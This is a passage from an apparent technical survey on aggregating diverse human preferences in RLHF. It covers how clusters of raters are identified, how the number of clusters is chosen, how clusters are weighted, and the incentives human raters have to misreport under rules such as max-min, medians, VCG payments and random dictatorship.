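Each of the six rankings occurs as often in mixture 1 as in mixture 2, but the clusters differ in size and in how much their raters care about A. Without a KL penalty, min-max regret gives A a probability of 0.50 for mixture 1 and 0.73 for mixture 2. To tell the mixtures apart, the developer would have to vary the set of responses or link several rankings from each rater.

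Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion for a population without discrete clusters. They assume that raters' utilities for n responses follow a joint normal distribution, whose correlations describe which responses the same people tend to like. With three or more responses, infinitely many sets of means and correlations fit any table of pairwise win rates. For example, if all the means are equal, raters split evenly on every pair, whatever the correlations. Data on which of three responses raters like best is enough to identify both the means and the correlations, apart from the overall level and scale of utility, which no choice data can determine.

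A developer could use these correlations to predict an individual's preferences, but a single normal distribution has no natural boundaries between clusters, so any division of the population into parties is the developer's decision. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own method, since real preferences probably lie on a continuum rather than fall into K separate types.

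Identifiable clusters can still be hard to learn in practice. In Chidambaram and colleagues' test with three invented personalities, two were exact opposites. Moving from pairs to triples raised accuracy for the opposites from 51.5 to 58.4 per cent and from 55.0 to 58.4 per cent, but lowered it for the third personality from 65.1 to 63.4 per cent. Triples helped where the theory predicts, but they left most of the gap to models trained with the true labels, which scored between 71 and 77 per cent.

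A rater choosing from three responses reads 50% more text than one comparing two. Comparing A with B and then B with C requires reading the same three responses, so triples and linked pairs should take similar effort. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers often collect rankings of several responses and then convert them into separate pairwise comparisons. Unless they keep the pairs linked, this removes the information that distinguishes the middle-B population from the middle-C one.

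### Ties and response times

Letting raters abstain shows directly how often they have no preference. Repeated forced choices can't show this, because a rater who has no preference and picks at random looks the same as one whose preference keeps changing. But abstentions alone can't reveal lasting disagreement, so Saravanan and colleagues recommend collecting both repeated choices and abstentions for a subset of questions.

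Their guarantees require a lot of data. If a developer sets thresholds for τ and α, and each true value is at least 0.1 away from its threshold, the bounds require about 61,300 ordinary comparisons, 15,300 repeated pairs and 960 answers with an abstain option to classify a single question correctly with 95 per cent confidence. These are cautious, worst-case bounds. In synthetic tests with 512 ordinary comparisons per question, at most 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with an abstain option were enough for reliable classification, but the synthetic raters followed the theory's assumptions exactly.

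One of those assumptions is that people with no preference choose at random when forced to pick. If they tend to pick the longer response or the one on the left, their choices shift the win rate and look like a real preference. An abstain option avoids this, but some raters may use it to skip difficult comparisons. An abstention also doesn't show whether the rater found the responses equally good, couldn't compare them or refused to answer.

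Graded answers are another option. Ge and colleagues show that one comparison per rater identifies the whole distribution if raters also report whether their preference is strong. This works only if everyone means the same thing by "strong". If people in one culture use the ends of a scale more readily than people in another, the developer may mistake this difference in response style for a difference in preference.

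Response times, which Sun and colleagues use to adapt to individual raters, may provide similar information without an extra question. In a population split 50 to 50, raters should respond quickly if they form two camps with firm preferences and slowly if they are indifferent. Response times are easy to record, but a slow answer may also mean that the rater reads slowly, has a long text to read or was interrupted.

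### Other reasons for finding the wrong clusters

An algorithm can also return the wrong clusters even when the data could in principle identify the right ones. The two problems have different remedies, so it is worth finding the cause before collecting more data.

| Problem | More raters, same questions | More runs of the algorithm | Richer questions or linked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters not identifiable | No help | No help | Can solve it |
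| Too few raters | Solves it | No help | Can help |
| Local optimum | No reliable help | Usually helps | No reliable help |
| Label switching | No help | No help | No help |

Small samples are a separate problem from identifiability. Suppose raters in the middle-B or middle-C population choose their preferred response only 70 per cent of the time. B then wins exactly one of its two comparisons for 58 per cent of raters in the middle-B population and 42 per cent in the middle-C population. About 100 raters are enough to tell the populations apart with 95 per cent confidence, but with only ten, the inference would often be wrong.

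Learning the clusters' preferences is also easier than working out which raters belong to each cluster. In the same middle-B population, 42 per cent of raters give a pair of answers that fits both clusters equally well. The other 58 per cent can be assigned to a cluster with only 84 per cent confidence. Recruiting more raters improves the estimate of each cluster's preferences but doesn't make any individual's membership more certain.

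Expectation-maximisation can stop at a local optimum, a solution that small steps can't improve although a better one exists elsewhere. It can also stop at a saddle point, where a better fit is close by but the algorithm doesn't move towards it. The usual response is to run the algorithm from many starting points and keep the solution that gives the data the highest probability.

These runs can also help to diagnose non-identifiability. If they end with different clusters that fit the data equally well, the data can't show which clusters are right. For example, with one comparison per rater and evenly split pairs, an algorithm that starts from either the middle-B or the middle-C clusters can't improve the fit by moving away from them. A developer can check further by simulating raters with known clusters, using the same questions and number of answers per person as the real dataset. If the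 algorithm can't recover those clusters even with a very large number of simulated raters and good starting points, the developer needs a different way of collecting data.

Label switching changes only the clusters' numbers. One run may call the raters who like short answers cluster 1, and another may call them cluster 2. Mathematicians usually ignore this when they call clusters identifiable, and Chidambaram and colleagues avoid it in their tests by matching each known group with the policy that suits it best. It doesn't affect max-min or equal-party weights, which treat all clusters alike. But if a developer averages the reward models for cluster 1 over several runs, opposite preferences can cancel out and leave a model that scores short and long answers alike. Weights assigned by number can also go to the wrong people after retraining, unless the developer first matches the new clusters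 to the old ones.

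## The number of clusters and their weights as value choices

A clustering algorithm needs a value for the number of clusters, usually called k. Some algorithms choose k themselves, but they use a rule that the developer picked. The choice of k can change how much influence a rater has. In the example of the 100 raters, going from two clusters to three under equal-party weights lowered A's probability in the NLHF policy from 0.50 to 0.16. The usual rules for choosing k don't take this effect into account.

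### How developers choose k

With the elbow method, the developer chooses the number of clusters, k, beyond which extra clusters help little. The developer picks a measure of error, such as the total squared distance between raters and the centre of their cluster, and finds the lowest achievable error for each k. *Clustering Redemption* (Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, 2018) defines the elbow as the k with the largest ratio of the error for k − 1 clusters to the error for k. If the errors for one to four clusters are 100, 50, 20 and 16, the ratios for two, three and four clusters are 2, 2.5 and 1.25, so the developer chooses three clusters.

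The silhouette score measures separation. For each rater, let a be the average distance to the other members of their cluster, and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The rater's score is

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b).

A score near 1 means the rater fits their cluster well, and a score near 0 means they are on a boundary. The developer calculates the average score for each of several values of k and keeps the k with the highest average.

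Neither the elbow method nor the silhouette method can return a single cluster, because the elbow's ratio starts at k = 2 and the silhouette needs a second cluster for comparison. A developer who relies on either will find at least two parties, even if the raters differ only because of careless mistakes.

Information criteria suit the mixture models that expectation-maximisation fits. Extra clusters never worsen the best fit, so these criteria charge for each extra parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) chooses the k that minimises

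−2 log L + p log n,

where L is the probability that the model gives to the data, p is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) replaces log n with 2.

The penalty sets a minimum size for a party. Suppose there are 1,000 raters and each extra cluster adds 21 parameters, 20 for its reward and one for its share of the raters. If a separate cluster for a minority raises log L by 2 for each member, adding it improves BIC when the minority has at least 37 members, and AIC when it has at least 11. If n is the number of comparisons, at 45 per rater, rather than the number of raters, BIC's minimum rises to 57.

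The minimum also depends on the number of raters. With 10,000 raters from the same population, and n again counting raters, BIC's minimum is 49 people, or 0.5 per cent of the sample instead of 3.7 per cent. Recruiting more people can therefore create more parties even though the population hasn't changed. The minimum works like the vote threshold a party must pass to enter a parliament, but nobody chose it for that purpose.

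Another approach is to fit the model to some of the comparisons and choose the k that best predicts the rest. This criterion, held-out likelihood, has no explicit penalty for extra clusters, but a cluster with 1 per cent of the comparisons has little effect on average accuracy, however badly the model predicts its members' choices.

Practical limits sometimes determine the number of clusters. Polis tries at most five groups, and Belay and colleagues tie the number of clusters to the number of labels per text and the available computing power. A developer who pays for five labels per text instead of three can therefore end up with five parties instead of three. Budgets, fit and separation are sensible considerations, but none of them measures whether the final policy is fair.

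### Kleinberg's theorem

Could a better algorithm settle k from the data alone? Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no clustering method can satisfy three conditions, each of which looks reasonable. For raters, the input is a table of distances between every two people, and the conditions are:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the clusters unchanged.
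- **Richness:** for every possible partition of the raters, some table of distances produces it.
- **Consistency:** moving members of the same cluster closer together and members of different clusters further apart leaves the clusters unchanged.

Choosing between two and three clusters shows the conflict. By richness, some distance table S produces clusters of 60 and 40, and another table T keeps the 60 together but splits the 40 into 25 and 15. If we multiply all the distances in T by a small enough number, every distance within the 60 and within the 40 becomes smaller than in S, and by scale invariance there are still three clusters. If we then increase the distances between the 60 and the 40 until they are at least as large as in S, there are still three clusters by consistency, because we have only moved different clusters apart. But the final table also differs from S only by having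 smaller distances within the 60 and the 40 and equal or larger distances between them, so consistency requires it to produce two clusters.

But compared with S, raters on the same side are now closer together and the two sides are at least as far apart. Consistency therefore also requires two clusters, which is a contradiction.

Every method violates at least one condition. Fixing k in advance violates richness, linking all raters who are closer than a fixed distance violates scale invariance, and the elbow method violates consistency. Cohen-Addad and colleagues argue that consistency is the condition that is too strict. If the 25 raters become more like one another, and so do the 15, a third cluster may be a sensible response to the new data.

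The amended conditions require the clusters to stay the same only if the elbow method's k stays the same. Single linkage, which joins raters through chains of close neighbours, satisfies these conditions. The k-means objective satisfies them when the clusters are very clear and similar in size. Each rater must be more than five times as far from any other cluster's centre as from their own, and the largest cluster can be at most one and a half times the size of the smallest. Clusters of 60, 25 and 15 fail the size condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover a large majority facing small minorities.

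Kleinberg's theorem concerns distances, so it applies to any objects being clustered, including raters. It supports the claim that choosing clusters requires a decision that the data don't supply, but it doesn't show that the decision is a moral one, because that depends on how the developer uses the clusters.

### Clusters for a purpose

von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, argue that nobody can judge a clustering without knowing why the user wants it and what the user will do with it. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, likewise holds that the truth of a clustering depends on its context and aims. In his view, clustering becomes scientific when researchers are open about their requirements, even if the answer isn't unique. He doesn't conclude that every clustering is as good as any other, since reality seems to force some distinctions on us.

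*Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) distinguishes "realist" aims, where researchers want to discover real structure, from "constructive" aims, where they divide data for practical reasons. Developers who use clusters as parties often have both aims, since they want to find real camps and also need a list of units for a formula. The two aims can call for different algorithms. K-means, for example, heavily penalises large distances within a cluster but ignores whether there are gaps between clusters, so it can split a large, varied camp.

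The right k also depends on the rule that uses the clusters. More clusters can help predict what a rater will like, as long as each has enough data. For max-min, the clusters have to separate people who disagree about the responses in question. Equal-party weights require more than either, because each cluster should deserve the same say as the others, and no measure of fit or separation can establish that.

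Tests with known groups don't establish how many parties a real population contains. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) points out that different clusterings can qualify as "true" on the same data, and that labels supplied in advance may not match any pattern an algorithm could find. Chakraborty and colleagues showed that their algorithm could recover two groups of simulated raters, but they had created those groups themselves.

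Clusters should at least stay similar when the sample changes. Von Luxburg and Ben-David state the principle in *Towards a Statistical Theory of Clustering* that clusters should reveal structure in the underlying data and not accidents of sampling. A developer can test this by repeatedly resampling the existing raters, clustering each sample, and checking how often the same pairs of people end up together. There seems to be little published evidence on whether opinion clusters pass this test. Stability alone can't determine the number of clusters, because a single cluster containing everyone is perfectly stable.

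### What happens when k varies

The most detailed sweep over k comes from researchers at Apple, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*. Their method, P-GRPO, modifies Group Relative Policy Optimization, which reinforces the responses that score above the average for the same prompt. P-GRPO instead compares each response's reward R with the past rewards for the user's cluster:

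(R − the cluster's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the cluster's rewards).

This stops a cluster whose members are hard to please from looking like a series of failures.

Wang and colleagues tested values of k from 1 to 50 on MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings by about 6,000 people. They gave the model, Qwen3-8B, a user's profile and viewing history and had it choose which of four films the user watched next. Disparity is the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served clusters.

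| k | Accuracy (%) | Disparity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 75.2 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 75.7 | 11.3 |
| 15 | 75.2 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 75.7 | 6.9 |
| 25 | 76.1 | 9.4 |
| 30 | 74.7 | 16.9 |
| 50 | 74.1 | 26.9 |

Disparity was lowest at k = 20, the value also selected using the silhouette score, and rose sharply at k = 30 and above. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to clusters with too little data. The agreement between the silhouette score and disparity is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset, and the table gives no margins of error. Selecting k by accuracy alone wouldn't have led to k = 20, because accuracy was slightly better at k = 25 and the same at k = 10, where disparity was 4.4 points higher.

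Disparity is hard to compare across values of k, because the gap between the best and worst of 50 small clusters will usually be larger than that between the best and worst of five large ones, even if the model serves everyone equally well. Suppose the true accuracy is 75 per cent for everyone and the test's 10,000 questions are spread evenly over the clusters. Chance alone then produces an average gap of about 2 points with five clusters, 7 with 20 and 14 with 50. The figure for k = 1 is also puzzling, because a single cluster has no gap. Wang and colleagues must have measured it over some other grouping, but they don't say which.

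In a related test, they kept k at 10 and replaced some users' cluster labels with random ones. Replacing half the labels lowered accuracy only from 75.7 to 74.3 per cent and raised disparity only from 11.3 to 12.0 points. So a developer who judged the clusters by accuracy might not notice that many people were in the wrong cluster.

The experiment tests personalisation, where the model gives different users different answers. Clusters therefore don't have to compromise on a single equilibrium policy, and the sweep can't show how k would change such a policy. The MovieLens clusters were also based on age, gender and occupation rather than preferences, so the experiment provides little evidence about clusters of people with similar judgements.

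Belay and colleagues clustered people by their judgements, using five clusters for one dataset and three for every other dataset that needed clustering. They didn't compare different numbers of clusters on the same data, and they leave other numbers to future work.

### Other settings that create parties

The mix of questions can determine both k and which raters are grouped together. Suppose all 60 raters who prefer A like bullet points, as do 25 of the 40 who prefer B. The other 15 dislike them. Everyone answers many questions, some about the subject that divides A from B and some about formatting, and each answer has a 90 per cent chance of matching the rater's real preference. The distance between two raters is the share of questions on which their answers differ. The next table shows the silhouette scores for the best split into two clusters and for three clusters, and the share of the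 total weight that supports A if the chosen clusters have equal weight.

| Questions about formatting | Two clusters | Three clusters | Chosen clusters | Support for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 60 and 40 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.64 | 60, 25 and 15 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.34 | 85 and 15 | 35% |

Each person's preferences are the same in every row. An engineer who adds formatting questions to improve the model's layout could reduce the influence of people who prefer A on an unrelated subject.

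The distance measure can matter as much as the questions. Suppose three raters score the same three responses. The first gives 9, 8 and 7, the second gives 5, 4 and 3, and the third gives 7, 8 and 9. Ordinary distance between the scores groups the first and third raters, although they rank the responses in opposite orders. Correlation groups the first and second, whose rankings match. A developer who wants parties with shared preferences would probably choose correlation, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the second rater dislikes all three responses.

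Developers may also discard small clusters or merge them into larger ones. Suppose 15 per cent of a population holds a minority view, and the developer recruits 100 people at random and requires at least 15 members per cluster. In about 46 per cent of samples, fewer than 15 of the recruits hold that view, so the people who hold it get no cluster and don't count as a party. A group that the developer didn't recruit can't form a cluster under any setting.

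What is clustered can also vary. For a dataset of book reviews without user profiles, Wang and colleagues used each review's star rating as its cluster. Someone who loves one book and hates the next then belongs to two clusters, so these clusters group moods or opinions of books rather than people.

### How much each cluster should count

Weighting each cluster by its share of the population has the simplest justification, which is that each rater counts the same however the developer draws the clusters. But with these weights, the same minority can lose on every prompt under NLHF.

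Equal-party weights treat the cluster as the unit that deserves a say, much as each country has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly. This can protect a small community with a distinct way of life from always being outvoted. A weaker argument for equal weights is that the sample may be unrepresentative, since a cluster's share of the raters may reflect who was easy to recruit. Equal weights are no better as an estimate of the clusters' true shares, and a developer who knows about the bias can correct the shares directly. The argument that each cluster deserves a say is more convincing, provided that the clusters would exist without the algorithm, as countries do. A cluster that appears because someone added questions about bullet points has a much weaker claim to a vote.

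Square-root weights are a compromise, but they also have their own justification, which goes back to Lionel Penrose's 1946 study of voting between nations. Suppose a group of n people casts a single vote for the option most of its members support, and the members decide independently. The chance that one member's vote decides the group's choice is about √(2/(πn)), which is 8 per cent in a group of 100 and 0.8 per cent in a group of 10,000. Because a member of the larger group is a tenth as likely to be decisive, that group should have about ten times the influence of the smaller one to give everyone the same influence on the final result, although it has a hundred times as many members.

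In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) ask which weights maximise total expected utility when each country sends one representative to vote. They conclude that a country's weight should equal its expected surplus of support, meaning the number of citizens who agree with the representative's vote minus the number who disagree. If 62 per cent agree and 38 per cent disagree, the surplus is 24 per cent of the population.

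Their smallest example has two countries with one person each and a third with three people. Each person is equally likely to support either option, independently of the others, and gains 1 if that option wins and loses 1 if it doesn't. Weights of 1, 1 and 3 let the third country decide alone, and total expected utility is 1.5. A country's expected surplus is the average margin of its majority over its minority. This is 1 for each single-person country and 1.5 for the third, whose three people often disagree. Using these surpluses as weights lets any two countries outvote the third and raises the total to 1.75.

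How the surplus grows with population depends on how correlated people's preferences are. Barberà and Jackson model each country as a set of equal blocks, with perfect agreement within a block and only chance agreement between blocks. If every country has the same number of blocks, the best weights are proportional to population. If blocks are the same size everywhere, larger countries have more of them, and the weights grow roughly with the square root of population. With blocks of one million people, Germany has 83 blocks but a weight of only 7.3, compared with 1 for a country with a single block.

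The case for square-root weights is weaker for preference clusters. Members of a good cluster agree with one another on the subjects that define it, so the cluster's surplus (its majority minus its minority) is close to its size, and the best weights are close to population shares. Square-root weights are better suited to a demographic group with little internal agreement, but only if the group casts a single vote. A single vote for A doesn't show whether 51 or 100 per cent of the group supports it, and the weights compensate for that missing information. An averaged kernel keeps the margin of support, and multiplying this margin by the group's size gives the actual surplus on that pair of responses, so population shares are again the natural choice.

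The theorem also assumes that preferences in one unit are independent of those in another. Two clusters that an algorithm separated because they give opposite answers violate this assumption, and without it the best rule may not be a weighted vote. A high total also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, two countries have one block each and a third has five, and any two countries can win a vote together. If the third country grows to seven blocks, its best weight exceeds the other two combined, so the small countries lose all their influence.

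### Is k a hidden value choice?

Critics can argue that developers present k, the number of clusters, as a technical setting when it actually decides whose preferences count. How far they are right depends on the rule. They are wrong about NLHF with averaged kernels and population-share weights, but right about equal-party weights. Under max-min, k matters only if a split separates people who disagree.

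The learning rate and k both affect the trained model, but k is a value choice under equal-party weights because changing it changes the training target, whereas a better learning rate helps the model reach an agreed target. Some questions about k are still empirical. A developer can use linked or repeated answers to tell whether a 60 to 40 split comes from two camps or from one group of inconsistent raters. Once the developer knows that the 25 and the 15 agree about A and disagree about bullet points, deciding whether they are one party or two is a value judgement.

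One remedy is to report results for a range of k. If the policy barely changes between two clusters and six, the choice of k matters little. A large change shows that the choice matters, but the developer still has to deploy one model. The reports should also include a measure that doesn't depend on k, such as how many raters dislike the model's answers, because gaps between clusters tend to grow as the clusters get smaller.

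Choosing k by a stated criterion follows Hennig's advice about openness. If developers commit to the criterion before training, they can't try several values of k and keep the one whose policy they like. But an open criterion may still be wrong. Publishing the BIC formula doesn't explain why 37 people should form a party and 36 shouldn't. Developers would do better to state the threshold in terms that people can argue about. For example, any group with at least 3 per cent of the raters could count as a party if it disagrees with the majority on a published list of questions.

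Developers could also let the people affected decide. Wang and colleagues recommend letting users see their assigned group, change it or opt out of personalisation. This works well for a personalised model, where one user's choice mainly affects that user's answers. With a single shared policy, each such choice changes the result for everyone. A vote on k would also need weights. Under equal-party weights, the 60 raters who prefer A lose influence when the other side splits, so they would vote for two clusters. They would win if each rater had one vote but lose if each of the three clusters had one vote. A consultation before any vote could still be useful, because it would reveal whether people who dislike bullet points want separate representation.

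## How the choice of players changes the incentive to misreport

The methods described so far treat raters' answers as honest. If people answer strategically, the policy depends on an equilibrium between their reports. How much a player can gain by misreporting depends on the rule for combining reports and on whether the player is a person, a demographic group or a cluster.

### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

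Suppose that groups X and Y from the example of the 100 raters each report to the developer the share of their members who prefer A to B. The true shares are 71 per cent in X and 33 per cent in Y. The developer weights the reported shares by group size and trains with NLHF at β = 0.1. The table shows the resulting probability of A.

| | Y reports 33% | Y reports 0% |
|---|---|---|
| X reports 71% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
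| X reports 100% | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Most members of X prefer A, so X does better by reporting 100 per cent support for A whatever Y reports. Y does better by reporting 0 per cent whatever X reports. Both groups exaggerate at the equilibrium, and A's probability is 0.88 instead of 0.73. The larger group gains because its exaggeration has more weight. The reports also hide the minority inside each group, as a majority vote in each group would.

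This incentive disappears if the players are the 100 individuals and each has a firm preference. They already give the strongest answer available, so a lie would only help the response they like less. A rater with a weaker preference, who would honestly choose A 70 per cent of the time, can still exaggerate by always choosing A.

With three or more responses, even people with firm preferences can gain by lying. In the five-person colour example, RLHF favours red because its Borda count is 7 to blue's 6. If two of the three people who rank blue first claim to prefer green to red, red's count falls to 5 and blue wins. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out that the Borda count can give raters this incentive under ordinary pooled training.

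### A majority and a minority

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a system that averages people's preference vectors, lists of the weights they give to the features of an outcome. Other researchers had proposed such a system for the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash.

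In the model, a minority makes up a share α of the population and the majority makes up the rest. Each group reports one vector, and the system uses the weighted average of the two to decide every case. Only a vector's direction matters, so every report has a length of one. The angle between the true vectors is 0° if the groups agree completely and 180° if they want opposite things.

Even when both groups report honestly, the minority wins a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population. If it makes up 30 per cent of the population and the angle between the groups' vectors is 90°, the average vector points 23° away from the majority's, so the minority wins 23/90 of the disputes, or 26 per cent. The next table gives the results for other cases, along with the angle below which the game has a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which neither group randomises its report.

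| Minority's share | Disputes won at 90°, honest reports | Disputes won at 150°, honest reports | Equilibrium exists below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 2% | 174° |
| 30% | 26% | 13% | 155° |
| 45% | 44% | 36% | 125° |

If the groups report strategically, the majority has enough weight to offset any report by the minority and make the average match its own true preferences, so it wins every dispute at any pure-strategy equilibrium. With a minority of 30 per cent and an angle of 90° between the groups' vectors, the majority tilts its report 25° away from the minority's vector. The minority's best reply is to report honestly, and the share of disputes it wins falls from 26 per cent to zero.

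Feffer and colleagues prove that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups' true vectors is less than

180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α)).

The arcsine is the largest angle by which the minority can turn the average away from the majority's report. The condition fails when the groups are close in size and almost opposed. If the minority is 45 per cent and its true vector is 150° from the majority's, the majority has to tilt its report by 55° to cancel the minority's pull. The report is then 205° from the minority's true vector in one direction round the circle but only 155° in the other, so the minority does better by pulling the average the shorter way round. The majority then reverses its tilt, the minority switches back, and the reports never settle.

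The model assumes that everyone in a group has the same preferences and that each group acts as a single player. The first assumption fits a well-separated cluster better than a demographic group. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members would reach the same result without colluding, because each wants what the group wants. But members who can't coordinate might settle on reports where none of them would gain by changing their own report alone, even though they would all gain by changing together.

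### One dishonest rater

A rule is strategyproof if no party can do better by lying, whatever the others report. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor Pessimistic Social Welfare, a utilitarian method by Zhong and colleagues, is strategyproof.

The paper's example for the utilitarian method has two raters. Response A has half a unit each of two features, here called detail and warmth. Response B has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. Rater 1 values only detail and rater 2 values only warmth, so A has the higher total utility, 1 against 0.75. If rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth, A appears to be worth nothing to them, and its total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75. The method then chooses B, and rater 1's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

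The same lie works against max-min if rater 2 gives half a unit of weight to each feature. Honest reports give both raters 0.5 from A, while B would give rater 2 only 0.375. After the lie, rater 1 appears to get nothing from A, so max-min moves towards B. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that max-min always chooses B, but this is true only if the policy can't mix responses. If it can, max-min gives B a probability of 57 per cent, and rater 1's utility still rises to 0.64.

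One rater who misreports can make the result much worse for everyone else. Suppose 100 honest raters each value A at 0.1 and B at 0. Another rater values A at 0 and B at 0.01, but reports a reward of 11 for B by pretending to care intensely about rhyme, which only B has. The reported totals are 10 for A and 11 for B, so a rule that adds rewards chooses B. True total utility is then 0.01, when choosing A would have given 10.

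Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that the loss can be almost total, however many honest raters there are. The case is extreme because a reward difference of 0.1 means the honest raters choose A only 52.5 per cent of the time. An averaged kernel would limit the liar to one vote in 101, so A would still win 52 per cent of comparisons.

Removing the incentive to misreport altogether can reduce welfare just as much. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/N of the best achievable welfare with N strategic parties. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between one fixed pair of options. Randomised strategyproof rules can only mix rules of these two kinds.

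Suppose 100 raters each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to that rater and nothing to anyone else, and all value the same second choice at 0.99. The second choice has a total value of 99, but a rule that follows one rater chooses that rater's favourite, which has a total value of 1.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by restricting the problem. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each rater's feature weights, with a range of plausible values, from that rater's own comparisons. It then takes the median weight for each feature across raters. The ranges allow many plausible medians, and the algorithm chooses the policy whose worst result across them is best.

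Raters gain little by exaggerating when their weights are combined by taking the median. If three raters' weights on warmth are −1, 0.5 and 2, the mean and the median are both 0.5. If the third rater reports 200 instead of 2, the mean rises to 66.5 but the median doesn't change.

The guarantee has demanding conditions:

- Every rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features.
- The developer can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. Otherwise, a rater might misreport a weight on one feature to change another, for example by claiming to dislike long answers in order to get less detail.
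- Each rater's comparisons cover all the policies that different reports might produce.

Under these conditions, a rater's possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater. But the bound on lost welfare includes a term proportional to N/√n, where N is the number of raters. To keep that term constant while going from 10 raters to 1,500, the developer would need 22,500 times as many comparisons from each rater, and PRISM has about 45 per person.

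The welfare guarantee also relies on the median being close to the mean when there are many raters, which holds if preferences are spread symmetrically. But if 60 per cent of raters have a weight of −1 on warmth and 40 per cent have a weight of 3, the mean is 0.6 and the median is −1, however many people the developer recruits. The algorithm then makes answers colder, although warmer answers would give higher average utility. Feffer and colleagues make the related objection that, with two groups whose members share the same preferences, the median lets the larger group win every dispute even when everybody is honest.

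### Does it help to have fewer parties?

The 1/N limit seems to favour coarse partitions. No strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/1,500 of the best achievable welfare with 1,500 individual parties, or more than a fifth with five parties. Because these are upper limits, having fewer parties allows a better guarantee but doesn't ensure one.

The comparison also assumes that each party submits a single, joint report. A hospital or a trade union can do this by choosing a representative, though its members may then have reason to mislead that person. The members of an inferred cluster have no way to agree on a report. The cluster's reward model comes from their separate answers, and each of them can lie. If an algorithm sorts 1,500 independent raters into five clusters, there are still 1,500 people making strategic choices, so N is 1,500. The same is true of a demographic group whose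 members answer separately.

Fewer parties mean more data for each. This reduces the estimation errors that leave some incentive to lie under the pessimistic median, but it doesn't make a group's members act together.

### Charging groups for their influence

When each group submits a single report, payments can make honesty the best choice. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider several organisations, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of a model. Each organisation reports a reward model and how many members it has. The provider maximises the sum of the groups' utilities, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model.

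Without payments, a group that sees some value in every response can gain by lying, whatever the others report. One way is to understate the value of the response it likes least. A group can also claim to have more members than it has.

Each group pays for the loss its participation causes the others. To calculate this loss, the provider takes the others' welfare, including the penalty, under the model it would train without the group and subtracts their welfare under the model it actually trains. This is a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, a standard tool in auction design.

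Suppose one group has 60 members who each value A at 1, and another has 40 members who each value B at 1. Ignoring the penalty, the provider chooses A if both groups report honestly. The larger group gains 60 and pays 40, because the smaller group would otherwise have got B. If the smaller group claims to have 70 members, the provider chooses B. The smaller group then gains 40 in true utility but pays 60, so it does better by reporting honestly.

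Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this using Meta's open model Llama 2 7B. In one experiment, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones. In the second, the groups cared about the quality and the faithfulness of summaries. A group could increase its utility before payments by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group. Once payments were included, honesty gave the best result in every case. Reward models stood in for the groups, and the researchers chose the misreports, so the experiments confirm that the incentives work as calculated but don't show how often real organisations would lie.

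The payment only works for objectives that add up the parties' utilities, so it doesn't cover max-min or Nash bargaining. Calculating it exactly takes one extra training run for each group. Stopping these runs early reduces the compute and keeps honest reporting optimal, but can make some payments negative. Another version uses saved checkpoints from the main run and needs no extra training, but no longer strictly guarantees honesty.

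Charging hospitals may be reasonable, but developers usually pay individual raters, and a fee for influence would exclude people who can't afford it. Hao and Duan, included in Cai and colleagues' survey, instead adjust raters' weights over time to reward accuracy. This suits questions with a correct answer better than disagreements about values.

### Choosing a rater at random

Random dictatorship removes the incentive to misreport without using payments. The system picks one rater at random and follows that person's preferences. Lying can't change a rater's chance of being picked, and a rater who is picked would only get a worse answer by lying. In the 100-rater example, this method chooses A with probability 0.60. In Feffer and colleagues' model, the share of disputes the minority wins exactly equals its share of the population.

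*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single model can reproduce the lottery's expected results for every rater, exactly or to any desired accuracy. This result assumes that utilities are linear in known features and that the model chooses between two options at a time. Under these assumptions, settling each choice by a vote is also strategyproof, provided that more votes for an option never make it less likely to be chosen. Raters report only which option they prefer, so they can't exaggerate how much they care.

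Pooled RLHF can be strategyproof in the special case where the choices in training match those in deployment, raters never make careless mistakes, and the model makes each choice with the probabilities fitted in training. In the colour example, training instead pushes the policy towards the response with the highest reward, so raters can benefit from misreporting.

Random dictatorship can do badly when a few people care intensely and everyone else mildly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss has no upper limit, but the loss was limited in their four datasets on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. Feffer and colleagues mention the older objection that important social decisions shouldn't depend on chance.

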